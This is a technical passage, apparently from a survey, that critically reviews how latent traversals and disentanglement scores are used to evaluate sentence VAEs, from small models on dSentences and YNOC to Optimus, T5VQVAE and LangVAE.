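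| Without deletion | $1.5v$ | 25.1 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Without deletion | $2v$ | 57.5 | 27.4 | 139.8 |
| With deletion | $v$ | 36.2 | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| With deletion | $1.5v$ | 73.6 | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| With deletion | $2v$ | 91.8 | 7.3 | 61.8 |

Denoising makes sentences much more fluent after a large move, but it doesn't remove the conflict between changing the sentiment and keeping the content. At a BLEU of about 41, the denoising model reaches an accuracy of 36. Linear interpolation between the other model's results at $1.5v$ and $2v$ gives an accuracy of about 44 at the same BLEU.

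### Checking the density first

Before reading a row, a researcher can check whether its points lie where the decoder has had training:

1. Encode the training set and keep the mean $\mu_{nj}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{nj}$ of every variable $j$ for every example $n$.
2. For each point $z$ on the row, compute

$$\log q(z) = \log \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\prod_j \mathcal{N}\big(z_j;\ \mu_{nj},\ \sigma_{nj}^2\big).$$

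3. Compute the same quantity for the codes of sentences left out of training, and find the level that 99 per cent of them exceed.
4. Mark every point on the row that falls below this level.

In the restaurant example, the level is about 4.6 below the log-density at the centre of a cluster. The points at −1 and −0.5 pass, and those at 0, 0.5 and 1 fail.

The comparison codes must come from unseen sentences because each training sentence adds its own peak to $q(z)$. If the traversal starts from a mean, they should also be means. With 80 variables, the log-density at a random draw from one sentence's normal distribution is on average 40 lower than at the centre, so a threshold based on draws would accept almost any code. The formula needs the encoder's standard deviations as well as its means, since Kalinin notes that leaving out this uncertainty can substantially change the apparent overlap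 between groups.

Some recent decoders are trained on a wider region. During training, *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) adds random noise to each code before decoding it. For such a model, the formula should also include the noise variance. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reports reconstruction accuracy of around 0.92 under moderate noise, so its decoder tolerates some displacement. However, this tolerance may not extend to traversals, because they put the whole displacement into one variable, while random noise spreads it over all of them.

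The check can raise a false alarm, because moving an unused variable from 0 to 3 lowers the log-density by 4.5 without affecting the text. It also can't detect a populated region where neighboring points decode to unrelated sentences.

If the sentences deteriorate only at marked points, the researcher should shorten the row or choose another base point before calling the variable entangled. If they deteriorate at unmarked points, the cause is more likely to be the variable, the arrangement of the codes or a cascade of words than missing training data. A clean change at a marked point means the decoder has generalised beyond its training codes, at least from that base point.

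## Traversals on sentences whose factors are known

Nobody has a complete list of the factors behind restaurant reviews, so a researcher who traverses a model of them can't be sure which properties should stay fixed. This problem doesn't arise with artificial sentences, because a program generates each one from a known list of factors, much as another program drew the shapes dataset. Two studies from 2021 used such sentences and had different results. Mercatali and Freitas report that their model separates eight of nine factors. Zhang and colleagues found that traversing their best-scoring models changed little except the first symbol of a sequence.

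### The dSentences corpus

Mercatali and Freitas used dSentences, a text counterpart to the shapes dataset that M'Charrak (2018) built in *Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing (NLP) using Variational Autoencoders (VAE)*. M'Charrak listed 1,100 verb–object pairs by hand, so that "eat" is paired with "fruit" and never with "chair". A script then builds each sentence by conjugating the verb for subject, tense and style (progressive or not), adding a negation or forming a question when the factors require it, and putting "the" and a singular or plural object after the verb.

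The eight grammatical factors have 576 combinations. M'Charrak reports a corpus of 576,000 sentences, which fits 1,000 verb–object pairs, since 1,100 pairs would make 633,600 sentences. Mercatali and Freitas report 37,000 sentences. If their version still includes all 1,100 pairs, each pair appears in only about 34 of its 576 forms on average.

The wording of a sentence often doesn't show some of its factors. Gender, number and person have twelve combinations, but English has only six subject pronouns for them. Only "he" and "she" show gender, and "you" can be singular or plural. M'Charrak concedes both flaws.

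The starting sentence affects what a traversal can show. Mercatali and Freitas report a clean change of tense from "you will not attend the party" to "you did not attend the party". But "you" has the same form for every gender and number, so the output would have looked the same if the tense variable had also changed the subject's gender or number. Starting from "she will not attend the party" would have tested both.

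The hidden factors also limit the encoder's scores. If all combinations of factors are equally common, one sentence in six shows the gender and two in three show the subject's number. Even a perfect encoder then scores at most 0.17 for gender and 0.67 for number on the mutual information gap (MIG), and at most 0.87 averaged over all nine factors.

### Latent variables with a fixed set of values

A discrete latent variable takes one of a fixed set of values, unlike a continuous one, which can take any value. For each sentence, the encoder outputs a probability for every value, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a variable with three values. The model then samples one value according to these probabilities and passes it to the decoder as a one-hot vector, such as (1, 0, 0).

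Drawing a value causes a problem in training. Neural networks learn from the effect of small adjustments, but a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn value as it was. The Gumbel-Softmax trick replaces the draw with a smooth approximation:

$$c_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \alpha_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \alpha_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}, \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i).$$

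Here $\alpha_i$ is the probability of value $i$, each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the noise terms $g_i$ for the three probabilities above are 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3. At $\tau = 1$ the result is (0.58, 0.37, 0.05), and at $\tau = 0.1$ it is (0.99, 0.01, 0.00). Because the noise supplies the randomness, the result depends smoothly on the encoder's probabilities. M'Charrak describes starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training, but never to zero, where the gradients would become unmanageable.

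Traversing a discrete variable means keeping the other variables fixed and decoding once for each value. M'Charrak recommends first checking each variable's KL term, as with continuous variables, to find those that carry information. The traversal needs no range or step size, and the resulting row of sentences covers every value. But the row has no natural order, and a variable with 1,100 values produces 1,100 sentences.

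The row can still leave the region the decoder has learned. If the training codes stayed soft, like (0.58, 0.37, 0.05), the decoder may never have received the exact one-hot vectors a traversal uses. *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (Friede, Reimers and colleagues, 2023) measures how much rounding the soft codes to one-hot vectors changes the training objective. On most of the paper's image datasets, models with a small change had better disentanglement scores.

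### What the model knew in advance

Mercatali and Freitas's model, DCTC, combines discrete variables with a penalty on total correlation, the dependence among the latent variables. The penalty is "controlled" in that its capacity rises during training, as the capacity of the KL term does in other models.

They also gave the model the true number of factors and the number of values of each. This helps the model a good deal, even though no sentence had a label. A discrete variable with $n$ values can carry at most $\log n$ nats, which is 0.69 for two values, 1.10 for three and 7.00 for 1,100. Therefore only the largest variable can hold the verb–object pair, and a two-valued variable can't hold a three-valued factor such as tense.

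The sizes still don't determine which factor goes where. Consider two variables, $a$ and $b$, with two values each, and two factors, the subject's number and negation. A model could use this code:

| | $b = 0$ | $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$ | he attends the party | he does not attend the party |
| $a = 1$ | they do not attend the party | they attend the party |

Every combination has its own code, and the two variables are independent. Changing $b$ changes only the negation, but changing $a$ changes both factors. A penalty on total correlation can't rule out this encoding, for the same reason that independence couldn't rule out the rotated square decoder.

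Noise in the encoder may favour a code with one variable per factor. Suppose each variable has a 5 per cent chance of flipping before it reaches the decoder. The expected number of wrong factors per sentence is 0.10 with one variable per factor and 0.145 in the code above, where a flip in $a$ alone makes two factors wrong. If every wrong factor adds the same amount to the loss, training favours one variable per factor, much as noise favoured the original square decoder over the rotated one.

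Friede and colleagues provide evidence that discrete variables help even when the factor sizes are unknown, though only for images. They trained 50 ordinary VAEs and 50 discrete ones on pictures of a circle in different horizontal and vertical positions. The two positions affect the picture equally, so training an ordinary VAE doesn't favor latent axes that match them over rotated ones, and even the best of the 50 had a rotated latent space. The discrete models' axes generally matched the two positions, and these models scored better.

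However, their explanation depends on the categories having an order. They placed the categories of each variable at equal distances on a line, so the codes formed a grid. On a grid, the nearest neighbours lie along the axes and diagonal neighbours are at least $\sqrt2$ times as far away, which encourages the model to put similar pictures along the axes. Verb–object pairs have no such order, so it is unclear how much of this benefit carries over to dSentences.

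### Eight factors out of nine

Mercatali and Freitas compared nine models. A model passes the test for a factor if traversing a latent variable changes only that factor. Besides the models already introduced, the comparison includes CCI-VAE, which holds the KL term near a target; JointVAE, which has continuous and discrete variables; and VQVAE, which takes its codes from a learned table. It also includes CGT and ST-VAE, which come from work on controlling text.

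| Model | Factors passed, of 9 |
|---|---|
| DCTC | 8 |
| FactorVAE | 7 |
| β-TCVAE | 6 |
| CCI-VAE | 6 |
| β-VAE | 4 |
| JointVAE | 4 |
| CGT | 3 |
| ST-VAE | 3 |
| VQVAE | 2 |

All nine failed on verb style, the difference between "attend" and "be attending". The sentences contain enough information to learn it, since M'Charrak had earlier trained a continuous β-VAE on dSentences and found a clear link between verb style and particular latent variables at β = 5.

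The table gives only limited support to the idea that text needs discrete variables. DCTC comes first, but the next three models are continuous, and VQVAE, which is also discrete, comes last. FactorVAE has neither DCTC's discrete variables nor its list of factor sizes, yet it passes only one factor fewer than DCTC.

A difference of one may also be luck. The marks are pass or fail, with no success rate over many base sentences. The only rates that Mercatali and Freitas report by factor come from a separate test of style transfer. Suppose each of a model's variables gives a clean row from 60 per cent of base sentences, and each mark is based on a single base sentence. The model would then pass 5.4 factors on average, but it would pass seven or more 23 per cent of the time and four or fewer 27 per cent of the time. Two equally good models could easily differ as much as FactorVAE and β-VAE do.

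JointVAE's pass for the subject's number is doubtful for another reason, which is that Mercatali and Freitas describe the model as entangled on that factor in their examples of traversals. Perhaps it gives a clean row from some sentences and a mixed one from others, which a single mark can't show.

### When the pass counts and MIG disagree

Mercatali and Freitas also computed MIG for these models. FactorVAE, with seven passes, has a MIG of 0.18, and JointVAE, with four, has 0.35. FactorVAE is therefore clearly better than JointVAE on traversals but clearly worse on MIG.

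The two results are compatible. For each of the nine factors, MIG takes the gap between the most informative variable and the second most informative, then averages these gaps. If JointVAE's four passed factors account for its whole score, their average gap is 0.79. If FactorVAE's seven account for its whole score, their average gap is only 0.23. JointVAE would then encode a few factors very distinctly, while FactorVAE would encode many factors weakly or spread each over several variables. A factor encoded weakly or spread over several variables can still pass a traversal, because the test sets no minimum strength and doesn't penalise duplication.

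MIG also uses only the encoder, whereas a traversal uses the decoder. *Is Disentanglement enough?* (Pati, 2021) studied this difference in models that generate music. Supervised training gave highly disentangled codes, but without a strong decoder, changing those codes did not reliably control the music. A model could likewise have a high MIG on dSentences and still produce poor traversals.

A code that puts all the factors into one variable can also have a high MIG, as *FAVAE* showed. In M'Charrak's discrete models, which included one variable with about 1,100 values, MIG rose with β and was by far the highest at β = 10. But at β = 5, a matrix of mutual information showed that the largest variable encoded all nine factors, which reduces the KL penalty by leaving the other variables unused. At β = 0.5, the largest variable mainly encoded the verb–object pair, as M'Charrak had intended. M'Charrak's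 version of MIG, as written, also doesn't divide by each factor's entropy, so the verb–object pair counts for more than the other factors.

It isn't known whether JointVAE's score has a similar origin. The pass counts are more relevant for controlling sentences, but they would need to be supported by rates. MIG is more useful for reading factors off the code, provided that its underlying matrix shows different factors in different variables.

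### Two more corpora and six scores

Zhang and colleagues asked whether methods that work on images also work on text without any supervision. They built two corpora. The sentences in YNOC have four factors: a year, a name, an occupation and a city. With 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations, 30 cities and three templates, the corpus has 720,000 sentences. The templates are:

- in Y, N was a/an O in C
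- in Y's C, N was a/an O
- N was a/an O in C in Y

The choice of template affects word order but isn't one of the four factors. A model with four latent variables, like most in the study, therefore has five properties to encode.

The other corpus, POS, has more varied grammar. Its sentences are built from parts of speech, each with up to five possible words, as in "dogs really want small cats". Adjectives, adverbs and prepositions are optional, and a conjunction can join two clauses. Each part of speech counts as one factor. But a sentence always has at least two nouns and no word may occur twice, so choosing one noun restricts the others.

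Zhang and colleagues trained small recurrent VAEs, running each model five times from different random starts. The models included β-VAE, CCI-VAE and MAT-VAE, which adds a penalty that favours sparse codes, in which most variables are near zero for any given sentence. The models' averages on the six disentanglement scores were close, and scores varied widely between runs, so Zhang and colleagues could not name a best model. One version of MAT-VAE did best on YNOC but worse than a plain autoencoder on POS.

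Their figures for YNOC suggest a basic reason for the poor results:

| Model | KL term (nats) | Reconstruction loss (nats) | Active variables, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | – | 8.87 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.02 | 13.48 | 0.4 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.2 | 4.25 | 9.72 | 1.0 |
| CCI-VAE, target 10 | 10.00 | 9.48 | 3.4 |
| MAT-VAE, β = 0.01 | 15.38 | 7.12 | 3.2 |

Identifying one of the sentences takes $\log 720{,}000 = 13.49$ nats. The ordinary VAE collapsed, and its loss is almost exactly that number. Its decoder learned the rules of the corpus perfectly but had no information about which sentence to write. The β-VAE used only one variable, so it could not have encoded the four factors separately. Even the best reconstruction in the table leaves more than half of the 13.49 nats unexplained.

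Zhang and colleagues set β below 1 to prevent collapse. Higgins and colleagues had used values such as 4 and 250 on images to put extra pressure on the code, which was meant to produce disentanglement. A β of 0.2 removes that extra pressure and puts less on the code than an ordinary VAE does.

The same shortage affects their comparison of ways to feed $z$ to the decoder. Supplying $z$ alongside every input word worked best, and using it for the initial state as well brought no further gain. Contrary to what the researchers had expected, withholding the previous words from the decoder, so that it had to rely more on $z$, didn't help either. But they held the KL term at about 1.5 nats on YNOC, so none of these codes could have fully represented even the year, the smallest of the four factors, which requires 2.3 nats.

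### Moving one coordinate after another

To see what the models generate, Zhang and colleagues used their strings of four symbols, such as "A9 B17 C13 D3", in which each letter has 20 possible values. They compared the VAE with the highest Z-diff, the VAE with the highest MIG and an ideal code with one variable per letter.

Besides an ordinary interpolation, they moved from one latent vector to another in stages, one coordinate at a time. With three variables, the path from $(a_1, a_2, a_3)$ to $(b_1, b_2, b_3)$ goes like this:

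$$(a_1, a_2, a_3) \to (b_1, a_2, a_3) \to (b_1, b_2, a_3) \to (b_1, b_2, b_3).$$

Each arrow is a latent traversal, decoded at several points along the way, that starts at the vector where the previous traversal ended. The two endpoints were the codes of test-set strings, because random draws from the prior might have fallen in regions where the model had little training.

The strings at the end of each stage were:

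| | Ideal code | VAE with highest Z-diff | VAE with highest MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A9 B17 C13 D3 | A12 B14 C14 D12 | A9 B4 C10 D15 |
| After variable 1 | A15 B17 C13 D3 | A4 B14 C14 D12 | A12 B19 C10 D15 |
| After variable 2 | A15 B2 C13 D3 | A4 B14 C14 D12 | A12 B19 C10 D15 |
| After variable 3 | A15 B2 C8 D3 | A4 B14 C14 D12 | A12 B19 C10 D15 |
| After variable 4 | A15 B2 C8 D10 | A4 B14 C14 D12 | A12 B19 C10 D15 |

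With the ideal code, each variable changes its own letter. In both VAEs, only the first variable has any effect. It changes A in one VAE, and A and B together in the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the codes, despite their relatively high scores, are not disentangled enough for the disentanglement to show in the generated text.

The table suggests missing information more than mixed information. In the VAE with the highest Z-diff, the first and last strings have the same B, C and D. Two random strings would agree on all three only once in 8,000 cases. The encoded strings almost certainly differed there, and the decoder filled in default values because the code didn't contain the originals. By Mercatali and Freitas's rule, this model passes on letter A because one variable changes only that letter, but fails on the other three because the code doesn't contain them. This fits the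 tendency of text VAEs to store the opening words.

A code that contains only the first letter can still score fairly well on Z-diff. The classifier would always recognise when A is the fixed factor and would otherwise guess among B, C and D, for an accuracy of 50 per cent, twice chance. The "highest-scoring" model only had to score higher than the other candidates.

The ideal code also shows that a path through text looks little like a gradual change. The path from A9 to A15 passes through A20, A4, A3 and A13. This order isn't a fault in the code, because the researchers assigned the 20 values to random places along the axis. A viewer therefore has to look for changes in the right letter and can't expect the values to come in any particular order.

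Going through the coordinates in sequence tests every variable, but each from only one base point, and all in only one order. In the code for "he attends the party" above, moving $a$ and then $b$ gives a different sequence of sentences from moving $b$ and then $a$. Repeating the procedure in several orders and for many pairs of strings would show whether a variable's effect depends on the others.

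### Why the verdicts differ

The models alone can't explain the difference, since both studies included β-VAE and CCI-VAE. On dSentences, β-VAE passed on four factors and CCI-VAE on six.

The corpora differ greatly in how much information each factor requires, and this is probably the largest part of the explanation. Six of the nine factors in dSentences have two values and need 0.69 nats each, or 4.16 for all six. In YNOC, the name alone needs 3.69 nats. The β-VAE whose KL term was 4.25 nats could encode little more than the name, though 4.25 nats would just suffice for all six two-valued factors of dSentences. Counting passed factors therefore favours a corpus with many factors that need little information. It also gives the subject's grammatical number the same weight as the choice among 1,100 verb–object pairs.

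DCTC was also given the factors' sizes. This help is important, although its effect is hard to isolate. FactorVAE passed seven factors without being given their sizes, so the sizes can explain at most a small part of DCTC's passes. They may matter most for the verb–object pair. In M'Charrak's experiments, continuous models learned neither the pair nor the object's number at any β shown. A discrete model with a variable of the right size learned both at β = 0.5, though only after about 20 epochs. Because that model had both discrete variables and the right size, the experiment doesn't separate the benefits of the two. Training DCTC with nine variables of equal size would separate them.

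The two papers also judge models by different standards. Mercatali and Freitas counted a clean traversal as a pass, while Zhang and colleagues relied on scores over several runs and then examined two selected models. If Zhang and colleagues' models had been marked factor by factor, the verdict might have been less severe for the grammar of POS, but probably not for YNOC, where the codes lacked the information. Repeated runs of the nine models on dSentences might have shown how much of their ranking depends on the random start.

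### From artificial sentences to natural text

In both studies, a program chose each factor's value independently. Factors in natural text are correlated, and Träuble and colleagues showed that correlation makes VAEs more likely to mix factors in one latent variable. A model that separates tense from negation when every combination is equally common may not separate them in reviews if most complaints are in the past tense. Also, no one can say how many values a factor like topic or tone has.

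dSentences also leaves most of the meaning in a single factor. "Eat the fruit" and "drive the car" are just two of the 1,100 values, so a pass on that factor shows that the model can swap one pair for another. It doesn't show that one variable could change the object while another kept the verb, or that a model could separate subject matter from sentiment. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left meaning out of POS because a single meaning may involve several variables, which the available scores can't handle.

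The negative results don't transfer directly either. In YNOC, the name doesn't help the decoder predict the occupation or the city, so encoding it improves the prediction of only one word. In a news report, the topic affects many words, so encoding it could reduce the loss more than encoding any single word, at least until the opening words reveal the topic. Whether a model encodes the topic depends on the decoder and the training, and this can't be tested on a corpus of independent words.

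## Traversals in sentence models built on pretrained language models

The networks tested on dSentences and YNOC were small and trained only on those corpora. Since 2020, researchers have also built sentence VAEs from language models pretrained on large collections of English text. Their decoders produce fluent sentences on many subjects. But in this work, "traversal" often refers to a different procedure, which doesn't test whether one latent variable controls one property.

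### Joining two language models through a small vector

*Optimus* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2020) was the first large model of this kind. Its encoder is BERT, which reads a whole sentence at once, and its decoder is GPT-2, which writes one token at a time. A linear layer compresses BERT's summary of the sentence into the latent vector $z$.

GPT-2 was not pretrained to take a latent vector, so Optimus gives it $z$ in two ways. The first uses attention, which in each layer of GPT-2 compares the current position with a "key" for every available token, then takes a weighted average of the tokens' "values". Optimus turns $z$ into an extra key and value in each layer, so the decoder can attend to it like another token. The second adds a projection of $z$ to the vector of every input token. The first method worked much better than the second, and using both worked slightly better still.

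On the Penn Treebank, Optimus reached a perplexity of 23.6, against 24.2 for GPT-2 and at least 96.9 for earlier recurrent VAEs. But perplexity worsened when the code stored more information about the sentence. When Li, Gao and their co-authors raised the minimum KL allowance per variable from 0.05 to 1, the estimated mutual information between sentence and code rose from 3.8 to 8.2, and perplexity rose to 35.5.

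*LlaMaVAE* (2023) combines a Sentence-T5 encoder with a much larger decoder, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The latent vector has 768 variables and enters each layer as an additional key and value. LLaMA's hidden layers stay frozen, so the encoder has to learn codes that a fixed decoder can use.

*LangVAE and LangSpace* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets users swap in different pretrained encoders and decoders. Language models normally cache the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. LangVAE converts $z$ into extra cache entries for every layer and position, and interleaves them with the decoder's own. It keeps the pretrained weights fixed, which cuts the number of trained parameters by more than 95 per cent for decoders with 3 to 7 billion parameters. LangSpace is the companion software for analysing the resulting latent spaces.

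Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, argue that a single sentence vector loses information and that most of Optimus's attention heads tend to ignore it. Their model, T5VQVAE, instead keeps one vector per token and replaces each with the nearest of 10,000 vectors in a learned codebook. The decoder receives these as the keys and values of its cross-attention, through which T5's decoder accesses the input. Each token's code can carry up to $\log 10{,}000 = 9.2$ nats, or about 74 for a sentence of eight tokens. By comparison, one version of Optimus had a KL term of 15 nats on Yelp reviews. On sentences from science explanations, T5VQVAE reconstructed the input with a BLEU of 82, against 68 for the best version of Optimus.

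### Resampling around a seed sentence

Several of these studies use explanatory sentences such as "animals require oxygen for survival". The factors are semantic roles, which describe who does what to whom. The verb is the predicate (PRED), the doer is usually ARG0, and the thing acted on is usually ARG1. A role and the words that fill it form a role-content pair, such as ARG0-animals.

*Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, describes traversal as a random walk. One encodes a seed sentence, draws a new value for one coordinate while keeping the others fixed, and decodes the result. The outputs then form a collection of neighbours instead of an ordered row, and the reader checks which role-content pairs they share with the seed. For the seed "an automobile is a kind of vehicle", the thesis gives these neighbours:

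| Decoded sentence | Keeps "automobile" | Keeps "vehicle" |
|---|---|---|
| an automobile is a kind of moving object | yes | no |
| an automobile is a kind of object | yes | no |
| an airplane is a kind of vehicle | no | yes |
| a car is a kind of vehicle | no | yes |
| an airplane is used for carrying passengers | no | no |
| an airplane is a kind of object | no | no |

The thesis takes the repeated subject as a sign that role-content pairs are separated in the latent space. This evidence is thin, because only two of the six outputs keep the subject and the example doesn't show which coordinate produced each output. Neighbours of the seed in any reasonably smooth space would also share some words with it, whether or not the model had separated the roles.

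The results also depend on how new values are drawn. The traversal function in LangSpace replaces a coordinate with draws from a normal distribution with that coordinate's mean and variance. If these are the encoder's values for the seed sentence, the function moves the most informative variables the least, as happens in image traversals whose range is based on the encoder's standard deviation. A traversal that barely changes the sentence could then mean that the decoder ignores the coordinate or that the encoder is very sure of its value.

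In T5VQVAE, each "dimension" is a slot that holds a whole word. Resampling the third slot of "an animal requires warmth in cold environments" replaces "requires" with "needs", "must find", "brings" or "wants" and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. The design almost guarantees this precise control, because each word has its own code and the decoder has learned to copy. When Zhang, Carvalho and their co-authors trained the model to derive a conclusion from two premises, changing one slot also changed other parts of the sentence. For example, "a child is a kind of object" became "a boy is a kind of young object". Even when the model is only copying, a slot doesn't represent a property such as tense, because the verb sits in different slots in different sentences.

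### Steering a code towards a region

The thesis also describes a guided traversal, which uses labelled sentences to move a code from one region to another. To turn "causes" into "means", for example:

1. Encode many sentences with each verb, and train a decision tree to tell the two groups of codes apart. The tree asks about one coordinate at a time, such as whether variable 21 is at most −0.035.
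2. Find the shortest path in the tree between a "causes" group and a "means" group.
3. Encode the seed sentence and follow the path, changing one coordinate at each step to meet the next condition.
4. Decode after every change.

One such walk makes fifteen changes. Some of its sentences are:

| Change | Variable | Decoded sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | – | fire causes chemical change |
| 1 | 6 | fire causes chemical changes |
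| 4 | 27 | smoke can cause harm to organisms |
| 8 | 1 | fire means chemical change |
| 9 | 14 | waste means igneous metal |
| 10 | 6 | combustion means burning |
| 15 | 3 | fire is corrosive |

The eighth change produces exactly the intended sentence, but the walk continues and ends on a sentence with a different verb. In a test starting from 100 sentences with "cause", 71 per cent of the generated sentences had "mean". That rate is useful for steering, but it measures only the verb, so "waste means igneous metal" would count as a success.

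Each step changes a single coordinate, so the walk also shows how unstable the coordinates' effects are. Changing variable 6 first makes a noun plural. Nine changes later, changing it again turns "waste means igneous metal" into "combustion means burning", so no one could name a property that this variable controls from every base point.

### Measuring regions instead of coordinates

Zhang, Carvalho and their co-authors argue that scores for single dimensions are unreliable for such models. Sentences in a VAE's latent space cluster by combinations of role and content, and several dimensions jointly determine each role. A score that measures how much one dimension matters to a role can therefore miss a role that the code represents well.

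The rotated square decoder supports the point, because it separates size from position perfectly even though each of its variables affects both. A low score for those variables correctly indicates that they don't each track one property, but such a score can't establish whether the code separates roles at all. Carvalho and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, still provide Z-diff, MIG and other scores built on single dimensions in LangSpace.

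For T5VQVAE, the alternative is to count the codebook vectors, or centres, that represent a role-content pair and measure the distances between them. Fewer centres and smaller distances are supposed to mean better disentanglement. The last column of the table below is a correction, explained after the table.

| Role and content | Centres | Reported average distance | Average between different centres |
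|---|---|---|---|
| ARG0-animal | 3 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| ARG1-animal | 3 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| ARG2-animal | 4 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| PRED-is | 24 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| PRED-are | 6 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Modal "can" | 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Negation "not" | 2 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

The two centres for "not" are 0.51 apart, so an average of 0.25 makes sense only if it includes each centre's zero distance to itself. Removing those zeros moves "not" from the most compact pair to the second most spread out. The measure also captures compactness but not separation, so an encoder that gave every word the same code would have one centre per pair and a perfect distance of zero.

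The figures for "animal" as ARG0 and ARG1 are identical, including the largest and smallest distances. This would be expected if the model used the same three centres for both roles. A plot in the same paper also suggests this, since the clusters for one word in different roles overlap fully. Zhang, Carvalho and their co-authors acknowledge this overlap as poor disentanglement. The codebook seems to encode the word much more clearly than its role.

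The thesis uses a classifier, which does check separation. It reports accuracy as "separation" and recall, the share of a group's members that the classifier finds, as "density":

| Groups | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Verb "causes" or "means" | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Argument "water" or "something" | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Conditional or simple sentence | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The result for the two verbs is good. The highest accuracy is less impressive than it looks. If the classifier misses 52 per cent of one group but is wrong on only 5 per cent of all examples, that group can make up at most a tenth of the examples, so always guessing the other group would be right at least 90 per cent of the time. For sentence structure, 0.58 is close to chance if the groups are equally common.

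The thesis goes further and models each role-content region as a convex cone, so the sum of two codes in a region also lies in that region. Adding the codes of two sentences about animals should therefore give another sentence about animals, and it did in the printed examples. Across the corpus, though, addition preserved some role-content pairs less than half the time. The thesis suggests that small samples may be responsible, but if the cones were exact and the decoder faithful, addition would preserve the pair every time. The thesis also acknowledges that the regions overlap considerably. A later chapter uses labels to train an extra network that pulls codes towards the centres of their clusters.

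A third measure, interpolation smoothness, applies to a path between two sentences. It divides the direct distance by the total length of the steps:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \frac{d(s_0, s_T)}{\sum_{t} d(s_t, s_{t+1})}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the words of one sentence must move in meaning to match those of the other. Over 100 pairs of sentences, T5VQVAE averaged 0.65 and two versions of Optimus averaged 0.22 and 0.21, so Optimus took longer detours. But the models followed different kinds of path. Optimus used a straight line, while T5VQVAE chose a suitable codebook vector for each word at every step. The score also doesn't detect abrupt changes, since a path that repeats the first sentence nine times and then jumps to the last has a perfect score of 1.

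### Fluent sentences and hidden failures

When Shen and colleagues moved too far through a recurrent model's latent space, the model produced "the food is entirely and beef", an obvious failure. A pretrained decoder is more likely to produce an acceptable sentence about something else, which makes the failure harder to notice.

The Optimus traversals in the T5VQVAE paper show how checking only whether the subject is preserved can mislead. The seed is again "an animal requires warmth in cold environments". The table prints 24 outputs from six coordinates, and all 24 have "animals" as their subject, but only two mention warmth. Fourteen say that animals "must sense" something, and this phrase appears under all six coordinates.

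The same unexpected phrase appears whichever coordinate changes, so it probably comes from the base point. Optimus may have lost the warmth when it encoded the seed. The sentence decoded from the unchanged code would show whether this happened, but the table doesn't include it.

Interpolation can also produce grammatical nonsense. One interpolation in the thesis passes through a sentence containing "a neutron has a negative -10 electric charge". This sentence might score well on a measure of fluency, although the decoder has lost the facts in the two original sentences.

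Larger decoders can make the loss of information in $z$ harder to notice because they need less of it to produce fluent text. Fluent output is then weak evidence that $z$ holds the sentence. Giving the decoder another sentence's vector is still a useful test, since it measures how much the output depends on $z$, regardless of fluency.

Scores based on the encoder don't expose these failures. Carvalho and colleagues trained 12 pairs of encoder and decoder, each with and without role labels as additional input. BERT with GPT-2 and labels had the best reconstruction, with a BLEU of 84, but the lowest Z-diff, 0.43. Flan-T5 with GPT-2 and no labels had a BLEU of only 11 and a higher Z-diff, 0.50. Someone choosing between them by Z-diff would pick the model that can barely reproduce its input. Adding role labels improved reconstruction for nine of the 12 pairs, but raised Z-diff for seven and lowered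 it for five. (Their table also marks low Z-min-var values as better, whereas Kim and Mnih's original score is an accuracy, so the two aren't directly comparable.)

### What the field now asks of a latent space

*Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics*, which shares authors with T5VQVAE and LangVAE, lists four desirable properties of a latent space. The code should preserve the sentence's meaning, the geometry of the space should reflect the relevant attributes, changes to those attributes should combine consistently, and a user should be able to change one attribute locally. Researchers check the space with plots, information measures, classifiers and retrieval tests. They check the decoded text for fluency, reconstruction and success in changing the intended attribute. Traversal belongs to this second group of checks, alongside interpolation and vector arithmetic, as a source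 of "intuitive evidence".

The survey's definition of local control resembles the original test most closely. Suppose a user tries to set factor $f_k$ to the value $a'$, and the sentence changes from $x$ to $x'$. The model should satisfy

$$\Pr[f_k(x') = a'] \geq 1-\epsilon_{\text{set}}, \qquad \mathrm{dist}\big(f_j(x'), f_j(x)\big) \leq \epsilon_{\text{hold}} \quad \text{for all } j \neq k.$$

The first condition sets a success rate, and the second limits side effects. The factor may occupy a whole subspace, so the definition does not assume that factors lie along single coordinates. This is an improvement for sentences, because there is no good reason to expect a single coordinate to encode "the subject is an animal". Role-content pairs also cover meanings that the grammatical factors of dSentences leave out.

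Published results seldom measure both conditions together. The 71 per cent success rate for guided traversal measures only the first. A parser could check the second for grammatical factors, but not for the rest of the meaning. The survey warns that many metrics assume independence or linearity, that judgments of examples are subjective, that the classifiers used to confirm a change may be biased, and that better disentanglement scores don't always bring better generation.

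Success under the broader approach is weak evidence about individual variables, because a decision tree can find a route between two verbs even if every coordinate affects many properties. To test whether each coordinate controls a single property, as earlier traversals did, a researcher would have to move one coordinate through ordered values from many seeds and look for the same single change each time. The traversal probe in LangSpace already lets users choose the coordinates and decodes the results, but the examples that Carvalho and colleagues print show only the sentences, not the coordinate or the distance moved.

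## Measuring what one variable does to a sentence

A researcher can change the same variable in many base sentences and have a program count what changes, rather than reading a few printed sentences. The variance score does this for images and tables, using numbers. Words can't be averaged, so for text the researcher must first decide which parts of a sentence to compare.

### Counting changed subjects, verbs and objects

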